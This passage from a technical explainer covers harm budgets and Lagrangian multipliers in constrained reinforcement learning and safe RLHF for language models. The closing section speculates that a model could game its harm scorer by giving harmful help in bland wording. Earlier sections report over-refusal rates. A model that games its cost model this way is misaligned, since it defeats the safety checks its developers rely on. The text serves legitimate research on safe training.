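
$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{j<k} \big(J_c(\pi_j) - d\big)$$

Control engineers call a controller that reacts to a running total like this an integral controller. The total peaks just as harm comes back under budget, so the penalty is heaviest when the agent has already corrected its behaviour. In the workshop, it then takes nine considerate policies to offset the excess from one selfish policy. Spoor and colleagues attribute the oscillation and the frequent violations to this accumulation.

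The agent's response makes matters worse, because it is all or nothing. When λ drifts from 0.0117 to 0.0108, harm rises by 90 units.

The multiplier's exact response is equally abrupt. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a fixed policy with harm $c$ and a multiplier capped at $\lambda_{\max}$. The multiplier minimises $\lambda(d-c)$, which is a straight line in λ, so the answer is

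$$\lambda = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c < d \\ \text{anything from } 0 \text{ to } \lambda_{\max} & \text{if } c = d \\ \lambda_{\max} & \text{if } c > d \end{cases}$$

With a cap of 10, λ would then alternate between 0 and 10. When λ is 0, the agent keeps the key, which sends λ to 10. The agent then waits its turn, which sends λ back to 0. Average harm would be 49, almost three times the budget. Small steps avoid this by moving λ only part of the way, but the agent's behavior still jumps at λ = 1/90.

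Harm estimates also arrive late. Zhang and colleagues and *CSPO* both attribute oscillation to a multiplier that lags behind the policy. Suppose each harm figure in the workshop arrives one update late. The agent keeps the key under two policies in a row before λ reacts. λ then climbs to 0.0261 instead of 0.0189, and eighteen considerate policies follow. The average is still 17, but the cycle is twice as long.

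Even under the right policy, noise would keep the multiplier λ moving. An agent that keeps the key in 10% of episodes has an expected harm of 17, but its measured average over a batch of 30 episodes has a standard deviation of about 5, so λ typically moves by about 0.0005 per update. When λ is 1/90, any change in it pushes the agent towards one extreme or the other.

### A settled price and an unsettled policy

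Szepesvári demonstrates the oscillation in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* with a simulation that has one state, two actions and no noise. The agent takes the first action with probability $x$, which lowers its reward by $x$, and a constraint requires $x$ to be at least 1/2. The best choice is $x = 1/2$, and the correct multiplier is 1.

The simulation updates $x$ and λ together but with different step sizes. At update $k$, one has a step size of $1/k$ and the other $1/\sqrt{k}$. Both shrink during training, but the first shrinks faster, and only the variable with the smaller steps converges. If $x$ takes the smaller steps, the policy settles at 1/2. If λ takes them, the multiplier settles at 1 while $x$ keeps swinging between its extreme values.

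Borkar's algorithm gives the multiplier smaller steps so that the policy can adapt first. This causes trouble here because the fully adapted policy is $x = 0$ for any λ below 1 and $x = 1$ for any λ above 1, while at exactly 1 every $x$ is equally good. A proof that λ converges therefore establishes nothing about the policy that a company would deploy. According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs that use two speeds update the multiplier more slowly than the policy.

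He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks at random, Alice wins equally often whatever she does, but Bob can exploit her unless she also picks at random. Likewise, when λ is 1/90, every mixture of keeping and returning the key is optimal, but λ stays constant only under the one-in-ten mixture.

Slowing the policy instead of the multiplier works in the simulation. However, Szepesvári finds this method's oscillations and slow convergence worrying, and had not seen a complete analysis of it.

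### Adding friction with PID control

Neural-network policies change gradually, unlike the agent in the table. Let $p$ be the probability of keeping the key, so that the return is $-25 + p$ and the harm is $8 + 90p$. If $\eta_\pi$ is the policy's step size, each update is

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta_\pi(1 - 90\lambda) \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta(90p - 9)$$

The distance of $p$ from 0.1 is $u$, and the distance of λ from 1/90 is $v$. With very small steps, $\eta u^2 + \eta_\pi v^2$ stays constant, so $p$ and λ circle the solution without converging. With larger steps, this sum grows by a factor of $1 + 8100\,\eta\,\eta_\pi$ at every update, and $p$ and λ spiral outwards until one of them reaches a boundary.

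PID control, which Stooke and colleagues brought to this problem in 2020, supplies the friction. Its name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. If $\xi_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,D_k\big)$$

$$I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + \xi_k) \qquad D_k = \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)$$

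The integral term $I_k$ is the old running total, and with $K_P = K_D = 0$ the rule reduces to the ordinary update. The proportional term responds to the present excess and disappears as soon as harm is back on budget. In the pendulum picture, the proportional term shrinks $\eta u^2 + \eta_\pi v^2$ whenever $p$ is away from 0.1, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. The derivative term adds a penalty while harm is rising, even under budget, and adds nothing while harm is falling.

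PID control can't help an agent that jumps between extremes. Adding $K_P = 0.001$ to the run in the table changes the early policies, but the run soon returns to one selfish policy for every nine considerate ones. The integral term stays bounded only if average harm equals the budget of 17, and this ratio is the only one at which the selfish policy's harm of 98 and the considerate policy's harm of 8 average to 17.

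Optimistic updates are a close relative. They correct each step by the latest change in the excess:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(2\xi_k - \xi_{k-1})\big)$$

If harm has just fallen, the correction lowers λ sooner, as if harm will keep falling. Apart from the clipping at zero, these steps add up to $\eta$ times the running total of the excess plus $\eta$ times the latest excess, which is a PID controller with $K_P = K_I = \eta$ and no derivative term. ReLOAD (reinforcement learning with optimistic ascent-descent) applies the same correction to both the policy and the multiplier.

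### Penalising the square of the excess

An augmented Lagrangian changes what the agent maximises. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, written here for a single budget, the policy step is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big]$$

and λ then moves to $\max(0, \lambda + \rho(J_c(\pi) - d))$. The penalty factor $\rho$ sets how steeply the penalty grows with the excess. Because the penalty is curved, a mixed policy can now score strictly higher than either of the behaviours in it.

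This works well in the workshop. With $\rho = 0.001$ and λ starting at 0, the best first policy keeps the key in 22% of episodes and does 28.1 units of harm, which raises λ to exactly 1/90. The best second policy does exactly 17 units of harm, and neither λ nor the policy changes after that.

The penalty applies to the square of *average* harm, which no fixed per-step penalty can reproduce. An algorithm therefore has to measure the current excess, use $\lambda + \rho(J_c - d)$ as a temporary weight on harm, and change the policy only slightly before measuring again. If it fully optimised the policy for that temporary weight, the agent would jump to an extreme as before.

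*CSPO* adjusts the strength of this correction to the local slope. Its effective weight while over budget is

$$\lambda + \frac{\kappa\,(J_c - d)}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\nabla J_c$ measures how fast harm changes with the policy's parameters, $\kappa$ is the share of the excess to remove and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Where a small change in the policy alters harm a great deal, a strong correction would overshoot, so the extra weight is small. Where harm barely responds, the extra weight is large. The correction vanishes once the policy is within budget, so it leaves the solution of the original problem where it was.

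### Making both responses smooth

Entropy regularisation pays the agent a small bonus for acting at random, which turns its jump at 1/90 into a slope. If keeping or returning the key is a single decision and the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the agent keeps the key with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(90\lambda - 1)/\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same step size as in the table, the eighth policy keeps the key in 9.7% of episodes, and the multiplier settles at about 0.0136. So a single policy meets the budget, and the last one is safe to keep. At this step size, a bonus below about 0.036 leaves the slope so steep that the oscillation comes back. In a bigger problem, the bonus also makes the agent act at random where that serves no purpose, which lowers its reward.

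Quadratic regularisation smooths the multiplier's response by adding $\lambda^2/2\beta$ to the objective that λ minimises. For a policy with harm $c$ and budget $d$, the exact response is $\lambda = \max(0,\, \beta(c - d))$, which rises gradually from zero. Yu and colleagues point out that this multiplier stays at zero until the agent breaks the budget. The penalty also lasts only while the agent stays over budget. Holding λ at 1/90 requires a permanent excess of $1/(90\beta)$, which is 11.1 units for $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.11 for $\beta = 0.1$.

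Last-iterate convergence means that the policies themselves converge, not only their average. Müller and colleagues use both regularisers to achieve it. So do Ding and colleagues in their 2023 paper, which also analyses Szepesvári's two-state problem and extends the convergence proof to problems with too many states to list, where the algorithm has to rely on approximations. The regularisers move the point of convergence away from the true optimum, so weakening them makes the answer more accurate but slows convergence.

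### Structural Dual Adaptation

Yu and colleagues replace the gradual update of λ with a small calculation after each batch of episodes. If $R$ and $C$ are the return and harm of one episode, they choose the λ that minimises

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(R - \lambda C)/\tau}\big] + \lambda(d - c) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\tau$ and $\beta$ are settings. Minimising the first term means comparing harm across episodes, with more weight on those that score well after the penalty. Call that weighted average harm $m(\lambda)$. Between zero and its cap, the multiplier satisfies

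$$c + m(\lambda) = d + \lambda/\beta$$

and it is above zero whenever $c + m(0)$ exceeds the budget. No step size is involved, because a simple search finds λ directly, though $\tau$, $\beta$ and the cap still need values.

If every episode does the same harm, $m$ equals $c$, and the penalty starts at half the budget. In the workshop, with the default $\beta = 0.1$, the resting point has an expected harm of about 8.6, and the agent keeps the key in roughly one episode out of 160 and leaves half its budget unused. Yu and colleagues prove that a suitable $\beta$ makes the method reach the constrained optimum, but the formula for that $\beta$ contains the shadow price, which training was supposed to find. In the workshop, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.00065.

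Their proof that both the policy and the multiplier converge covers small problems with an entropy bonus, and it requires that each respond only weakly to the other. A smaller $\beta$ helps meet that condition but weakens the bound on violations, while a larger $\beta$ weakens the bound on lost reward.

The experiments are more encouraging. Two simulated robots had a cost limit of 25 that discouraged them from going too fast, and Yu and colleagues logged every update:

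| Robot and method | Updates over the limit | Average excess | Average change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant, Structural Dual Adaptation | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker, PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
| Walker, Structural Dual Adaptation | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

The multiplier moved at least ten times as much per update, but the agents broke the limit far less often. A smooth multiplier curve is therefore poor evidence that the agent's behaviour is steady.

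Some of the improvement comes from aiming for a lower cost. On the Ant, a comparison version whose penalty also started at half the limit, but didn't adapt to the current cost, was over the limit in 24.8% of updates. This suggests adaptation matters too, although the comparison version also ended with a higher average cost (25.5 against 19.7), so the two were not equally cautious.

Yu and colleagues also tested their method on 18 settings of HASARD, a set of first-person video-game tasks, where it was the only method to meet the cost limit every time. On the easiest level of a task about carrying weapons, it scored 19.5, twice the 9.7 of an agent trained with no cost penalty, which is hard to credit to the multiplier. The baselines came from archived runs, so other differences in training may explain part of that gap.

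### A multiplier for every state

A state-wise limit requires a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state, and Zhang and colleagues explain why such networks oscillate more than a single multiplier does. The network generalises, so a penalty for a dangerous state spreads to safe states nearby. As the policy changes, the agent also visits different states, and the network can lose the penalty for a rarely visited state where it is still needed.

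The usual update is part of the problem. Suppose a tiny network computes the delivery robot's wet-day multiplier as its dry-day multiplier plus an adjustment, with both terms starting at 0. With a limit of 5 on each kind of day, a robot that always crosses the garden is 15 over on wet days and 1 under on dry ones. One gradient step with step size $\eta$ raises the wet-day multiplier by $14.5\eta$. It also raises the dry-day multiplier by $7\eta$, even though dry days are within the limit.

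Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, works out the multiplier that each state $x$ should have and trains the network to match it:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho\,F(x)\big)$$

where $F(x)$ is the excess from that state onwards. In the robot's case, the targets are 0 for dry days and $15\rho$ for wet ones, and the tiny network can fit both exactly. ALaM also adds the squared penalty to the policy step, updates the multipliers less often than the policy, and increases $\rho$ up to a ceiling while violations remain large.

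Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that every limit point of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that return is concave and harm convex in the policy. The example of the robot at the garden gate shows how easily this assumption fails, because mixing two policies' action probabilities doesn't mix their outcomes in the same proportions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the standard workaround, which uses occupancy measures, is hard to extend to so many constraints. They also assume that the network can represent the multipliers exactly. In their experiments, ALaM stabilised training and did better than existing methods on both safety and return, so it may work well even where the proof's assumptions don't hold.

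### Several limits at once

With several budgets, each multiplier changes the policy that the others respond to. In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) tested PID control on a simulated ball that had to roll in a circle while staying inside a boundary, below a maximum speed and above a minimum speed. They tried two values of $K_P$, five of $K_I$ from 0.0001 to 1, and three of $K_D$, and ran each of the 30 combinations five times. Only a narrow range of values, such as $K_I = 0.001$, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits.

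Each curve averages over all values of the other two settings, so a good combination could have gone unnoticed. But a designer who chose PID control to avoid guessing a weight would still have to guess three gains.

Part of the difficulty is that the policy step adds all the penalties together. The corrections for two limits can point in opposite directions and cancel, so that both limits are enforced too weakly, or point the same way and make the step too large. Lim and Yoo avoid the running totals by solving a small constrained problem at each update that keeps the limits separate. On the circling tasks with two limits, their method met both limits for all three kinds of agent, while the PPO agents with PID multipliers didn't reliably follow the circle. Like CPO, the method isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy overall.

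### What 2,480 training runs found

Spoor and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of update rules, on four navigation tasks and four running tasks. After their search over 25 fixed weights, they compared the best fixed weight, the plain update and PID control at two cost limits per task. They repeated every experiment ten times, including the search, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

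The table gives average return and cost over the last 5% of training.

| Task and limit | Fixed weight | Plain update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Button, 10 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.5, 7.8 | 3.8, 15.6 |
| Button, 25 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 | 5.4, 24.9 |
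| Push, 10 | 0.9, 11.9 | 0.6, 8.9 | 2.0, 10.7 |
| Push, 25 | 5.0, 28.1 | 4.4, 25.4 | 5.5, 20.4 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292, 6.3 | 1,683, 24.5 | 1,444, 26.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980, 429 | 1,683, 358 | 1,713, 347 |
| Walker, 25 | 2,669, 3.0 | 3,128, 22.6 | 3,132, 29.8 |
| Walker, 400 | 4,334, 410 | 3,400, 382 | 4,089, 418 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862, 4.8 | 2,746, 22.3 | 2,965, 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089, 284 | 2,940, 315 | 3,366, 387 |
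| Ant, 25 | −2,602, 0.5 | 3,387, 27.8 | 3,332, 18.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023, 506 | 2,727, 323 | 2,204, 377 |

In seven of the 16 cases, the plain update had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. PID control did in six, and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining case, the Goal task with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. The plain update met the limit in 12 cases, and the other two methods met it in nine each.

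PID control's worst result was on the Goal task with a limit of 10, where it ended at a cost of 27.5. This may reflect the settings more than the method. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains, $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ with no derivative term, which made the method the same as the optimistic multiplier update apart from some smoothing. At 17.5 units over the limit, the integral term adds less than 0.002 to λ per update, or about 3 over the 1,750 updates in a run, so the multiplier may not have had time to rise far enough. Spoor and colleagues say that a wider search would reveal more about PID control.

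The fixed-weight runs also trace a frontier between return and cost for each task, and its slope varies a lot. On the Circle task, return climbs steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levels off. On the Button task, the slope is roughly constant. On the Hopper task, the frontier is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that.

A true frontier is concave, so it can't become steeper as the budget grows. The Hopper frontier's shape probably comes from agents that didn't reach their best performance in training, or from the smoothing of noisy results. A budget should be hardest to hold on a straight stretch, as on the Button task, because the same multiplier fits every budget along it. The workshop's frontier is also straight between 8 and 98.

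Because the best rule changed with the limit, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits from both steep and flat parts of its frontier:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

These limits are for comparing algorithms, not for deciding how much harm is acceptable. Most of them also differ from the limits in Spoor and colleagues' comparison, so that comparison doesn't show which rule would perform best at those limits.

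### Which policy to deploy

The last 5% of a run in that study covers about 87 policies, so an average cost of 9.6 under a limit of 10 could mean that all of them meet the limit, or that the cost cycles and many of them exceed it. Repeated runs also differed widely. With the plain update and a limit of 400, the HalfCheetah's average cost was 315, with a standard deviation of 191 between runs. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, and designers surely should when the policy will affect people.

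Deploying the last policy makes sense only if training has damped the oscillation and tests confirm that it has. In the workshop example, stopping undamped training at an arbitrary moment carries a one in ten chance of releasing an agent that keeps the key every time.

Deploying the average means saving many policies and drawing one at random for each episode. The early policies must be excluded, because the first 100 policies in the workshop average 18.8 units of harm, while any complete cycle after policy 8 averages 17. The draw must be repeated every episode, because a company that draws once and installs that policy everywhere still has a one-in-ten chance of getting the worst one.

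For most purposes, a selected policy is the better choice. The designer tests the saved policies and deploys the one with the highest return among those within the harm budget. In the workshop, that policy always returns the key, which gives up only a tenth of a step.

But the selected policy needs to be retested on new episodes. A policy that keeps the key in 2 episodes out of 15 has an expected harm of 20, but it has a 42% chance of appearing to meet the budget of 17 in a test of 30 episodes. If a designer tests ten such policies, at least one will almost certainly pass. Retesting the selected policy on about 730 new episodes would reduce the standard error of its measured harm to about 1 unit.

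## Harm budgets in training language models

A simulated robot's harm cost can be a simple count, such as how often it touches a vase. No simple count can detect whether a chatbot's answer would help someone launder money, so the harm cost has to come from a second model trained on people's judgements. How well a harm budget limits harm therefore depends on how accurate that model's scores are.

The rest of the method carries over easily. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state, and most of this work scores each answer as a whole. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to fine-tune chatbots, already trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. It also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from how it behaved before this training, because very high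 scores from an imperfect reward model can be misleading. *BeaverTails* (2023) added a cost model for harm and applied PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm used on simulated robots. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) set out the full method.

### What a cost of zero means

Dai and colleagues had annotators label each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. The annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they did not have to weigh one against the other. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

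The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(y_w) - C(y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w C(y_w)) + \log \sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big]$$

$y_w$ is the more harmful of two answers to the same prompt, and $y_l$ is the less harmful. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a safe one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher score. It depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it, and a score of zero would have no meaning if this were the only term. The label terms give zero a meaning by pushing harmful answers above it and safe ones below. Dai and colleagues describe zero as the score of an imaginary answer on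 the border between safe and harmful.

If the label terms fit well, each cost therefore corresponds to a probability that the answer is harmful: 50% for a cost of 0, 95% for a cost of 3, and 5% for a cost of −3.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because that is hard to enforce, they capped the average cost instead, and raised or lowered the multiplier according to a moving average of the cost scores. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and ran three rounds of training, each with new answers, annotations, and reward and cost models. The cap on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

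On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also rated the final model as more helpful. The improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because from the second round on the researchers also attacked the model, collected prompts that still produced harmful answers, and trained on those.

A separate comparison tested the learned multiplier against seven fixed weights on harm: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two lowest weights sacrificed harmlessness and the three highest sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the learned multiplier. The grid was coarse, with nothing between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

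### A threshold of 1.495

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid training separate reward and cost models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons directly. Suppose the objective is reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, minus a charge of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy $\pi$ then satisfies

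$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Any policy therefore implies a harm score for every answer, and the last term cancels when two answers share a prompt. The algorithm adjusts the policy until its implied harm scores fit people's comparisons:

1. Train one model on helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. This model stands in for the unknown reward $r$.
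2. For the current $\lambda$, train a second model on harm comparisons, using the formula above.
3. Sample answers from the second model, ask people whether each is safe, and estimate the average cost.
4. Raise or lower $\lambda$ accordingly, keep it between zero and a ceiling, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, pick one of the second models at random.

Du and colleagues prove that the lost reward and excess cost shrink towards zero given enough rounds, enough feedback and comparisons that cover enough of the possible answers. In their experiments, though, most versions skip steps 3 to 5 and fix $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The one adaptive version starts from the model trained with $\lambda = 2$ and uses a cost model from *Safe RLHF* because human feedback would be expensive. It runs for only 20 updates, during which the multiplier rises while cost is above the threshold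 and then falls.

They tried four thresholds:

| Threshold | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Du and colleagues chose a budget of 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which is how a designer tunes a fixed weight. The argument for a budget was that someone would first decide how much harm is tolerable and then accept whatever return was left. Nobody would choose 1.495 that way, because an answer with that cost has about an 82% chance of being harmful.

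The threshold also did not reliably predict the average cost measured in the evaluation. Training enforced the threshold with one cost model, but the evaluation used another, and under that second model the average cost was above the threshold in three of the four rows. When the threshold rose by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, the average cost rose by about 1.5. Chance may explain much of that increase, because there was only one result per threshold and each run had only 20 updates.

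A fixed weight of 3 gave an average cost of −10.6 and a reward of 0.14, both better than the 1.495 row. But the adaptive version does better in the main comparison, and Du and colleagues don't explain the conflict. A defender of budgets can fairly attribute these results to one short experiment. Even so, it is still hard to choose a threshold when its units mean nothing to the people it affects.

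### Credit for very safe answers

An average of these scores can also hide severely harmful answers. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation". In their example, one answer scores −10 and another scores 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a budget of zero, although the second answer is almost certainly harmful. Even the stricter threshold of −3 would let 46% of answers score 5 if the rest scored −10.

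A language model with a cap on its average harm score can offset a harmful answer by making a safe answer even safer. The delivery robot can't do this, because its harm cost never goes below zero, so taking extra care around one garden doesn't offset trampling another.

Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average cap did not make it safer. Their own method, RePO, replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(0, C)$, so safe answers count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. The two answers in the example then average 2.5, which exceeds the budget. The number of unsafe answers fell under RePO, but replacing the costs this way amounts to setting a budget of zero, so the multiplier can never come back down.

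### Budgets stated as rates

Scoring every harmful answer as 1 and every safe one as 0 also removes the credit. The budget then limits how often answers are harmful, like the limit that Roy and colleagues set on time spent in lava. It has the same drawback of ignoring severity, so instructions for making a poison count no more than an insult.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of budget to GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It does not use a critic.

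When GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, it can cancel the multiplier. Suppose two answers have harm scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and the reward is 1 minus harm. Without a penalty, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, which GRPO converts to +1 and −1. With a multiplier of 4, they become 0.5 and −3.5, which GRPO also converts to +1 and −1. Han (2026) found this in practice in *Safety as a Budget*. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet 10.2% of answers to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without a budget.

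When the reward also depends on other things, raising one multiplier changes the group's standard deviation and so shifts the weight on everything else. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. They tested this on a driving benchmark, with limits of 1% each on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The overall score on real scenes was 0.774, against 0.743 when they combined the terms before standardising. They tried only two sets of fixed weights, which scored between 0.445 and 0.623, below the 0.651 the model scored before this training.

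Even the best version missed its limits on those scenes. For example, it stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, against a target of 99%. The language test used school maths problems with limits on wrong answers and bad formatting, so its results are weak evidence about harm. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separate standardisation to robot-control models.

### When the scorer misjudges the rate

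A budget also needs a scorer that estimates the overall harm rate accurately, and a scorer can rank answers well without doing that. Han shows that if a scorer overstates the harm rate by $b$, a multiplier that settles between zero and its ceiling holds the true rate at the budget minus $b$. With a budget of 10%, the true rate will be 6% if the scorer reads 4 percentage points too high and 14% if it reads 4 points too low.

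Han trained a model that reads both images and text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) had already extended Safe RLHF to such models. The harm budget allowed harmful help in 10% of answers to harmful requests, and the refusal budget allowed refusals of 10% of harmless ones. The scorer, a small open model, measured a refusal rate of 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. No policy could meet the refusal budget under this scorer, so the refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed the model to answer more requests, which worked against the harm budget.

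Han's remedy is to label a few hundred training answers and fit a correction to the scores used for the penalty and the multiplier. All three rows use GRPO, and both budget rows standardise reward and costs separately:

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| budgets, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| budgets, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

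These results are averages over three runs, and the refusal figures come from only 100 requests. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the harmless ones.

In Han's other runs, which used a different scorer, a 10% harm budget pushed the multiplier up to 2 before it settled at about 1.4, and left 7.6% of answers harmful. A new run with a fixed weight of 2 did about as well, at 8.1%. The multiplier's final value, 1.42, worked poorly as a fixed weight. It left 12.0% of answers harmful, about the same as the 12.2% with no penalty. The weight of 2 didn't transfer to the small open scorer, where it left 9.7% harmful, compared with 7.1% for the corrected budget.

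Harm budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% produced harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Lower budgets led to less harm, but the model with the 5% budget still exceeded it when training stopped after 80 updates.

### Testing the model before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that can reject the trained model. They hold back some prompts and train on the others under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then score the model's answers to the held-back prompts and calculate

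$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $m$ scores, and $t$ depends on how small a chance of error the designer will accept. If the result is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". With 1,000 answers, a standard deviation of 4, a threshold of zero and a 5% chance of error, a model with an average cost of −0.3 passes and one with −0.2 fails.

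In tests on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced models that met the limit with high probability. The guarantee covers the average learned cost on prompts like those in the test, so it permits safety compensation, and any mistake in the cost model carries over to it. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that *Safe RLHF* used to make zero the border between safe and harmful responses. The method can therefore certify that the average cost is below zero, but the training loss doesn't tie zero to that border.

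### Back to a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give up the learned multiplier. They argue that its updates make training unstable and guarantee safety only on average over many updates, while a company deploys one model. Their objective is

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. It keeps the budget and penalises only the excess, much like the method of Sun and colleagues for robots. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$, so with a maximum reward of 10, a $\lambda$ of 100 keeps the excess to 0.1. In practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate $\lambda$ that they chose by trying several values, which brings back some of the guesswork that the multiplier was meant to remove.

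Human judges preferred the new model to the *Safe RLHF* model, with win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. But Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model as well as the multiplier, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the fixed penalty helped.

Their evidence against the old cost model is stronger. The cost model rated as unsafe an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the answer mentioned lockpicks. It marked only 94 of 1,000 answers from the *Safe RLHF* model as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. Dai and colleagues had measured its accuracy at 84% to 96% on their own test data, so a cost model can do well on familiar answers and badly on others.

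Pandit and colleagues also blame the loss function. Six answers to a prompt give fifteen comparisons but only six safety labels, so they argue that the rankings can push a safe answer's score above zero just because other answers are safer. This doesn't follow from the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' safety labels in every comparison. At a score of zero, the label pushes a safe answer's score down with a strength of 1/2 per comparison, while the comparison with a safer answer whose score is negative pushes it up with a strength of less than 1/2. Sensitivity to keywords seems a more likely cause of the errors.

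### Can the model exploit the scorer?

If a cost model gives higher harm scores to text with words like "dangerous", a language model could learn to give harmful help in bland language. A learned multiplier may make this worse, because it falls as the scores fall, which weakens the penalty on every kind of harm. A fixed weight would stay the same, though it would still multiply the same faulty scores.

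Han produced the second half of this process artificially, with a formula that made every harm score too low. The multiplier dropped to zero and 12.2% of answers were harmful, about the same as without a budget. None of these studies documents a language model learning to fool its cost model during training, so the danger is plausible here but undemonstrated.

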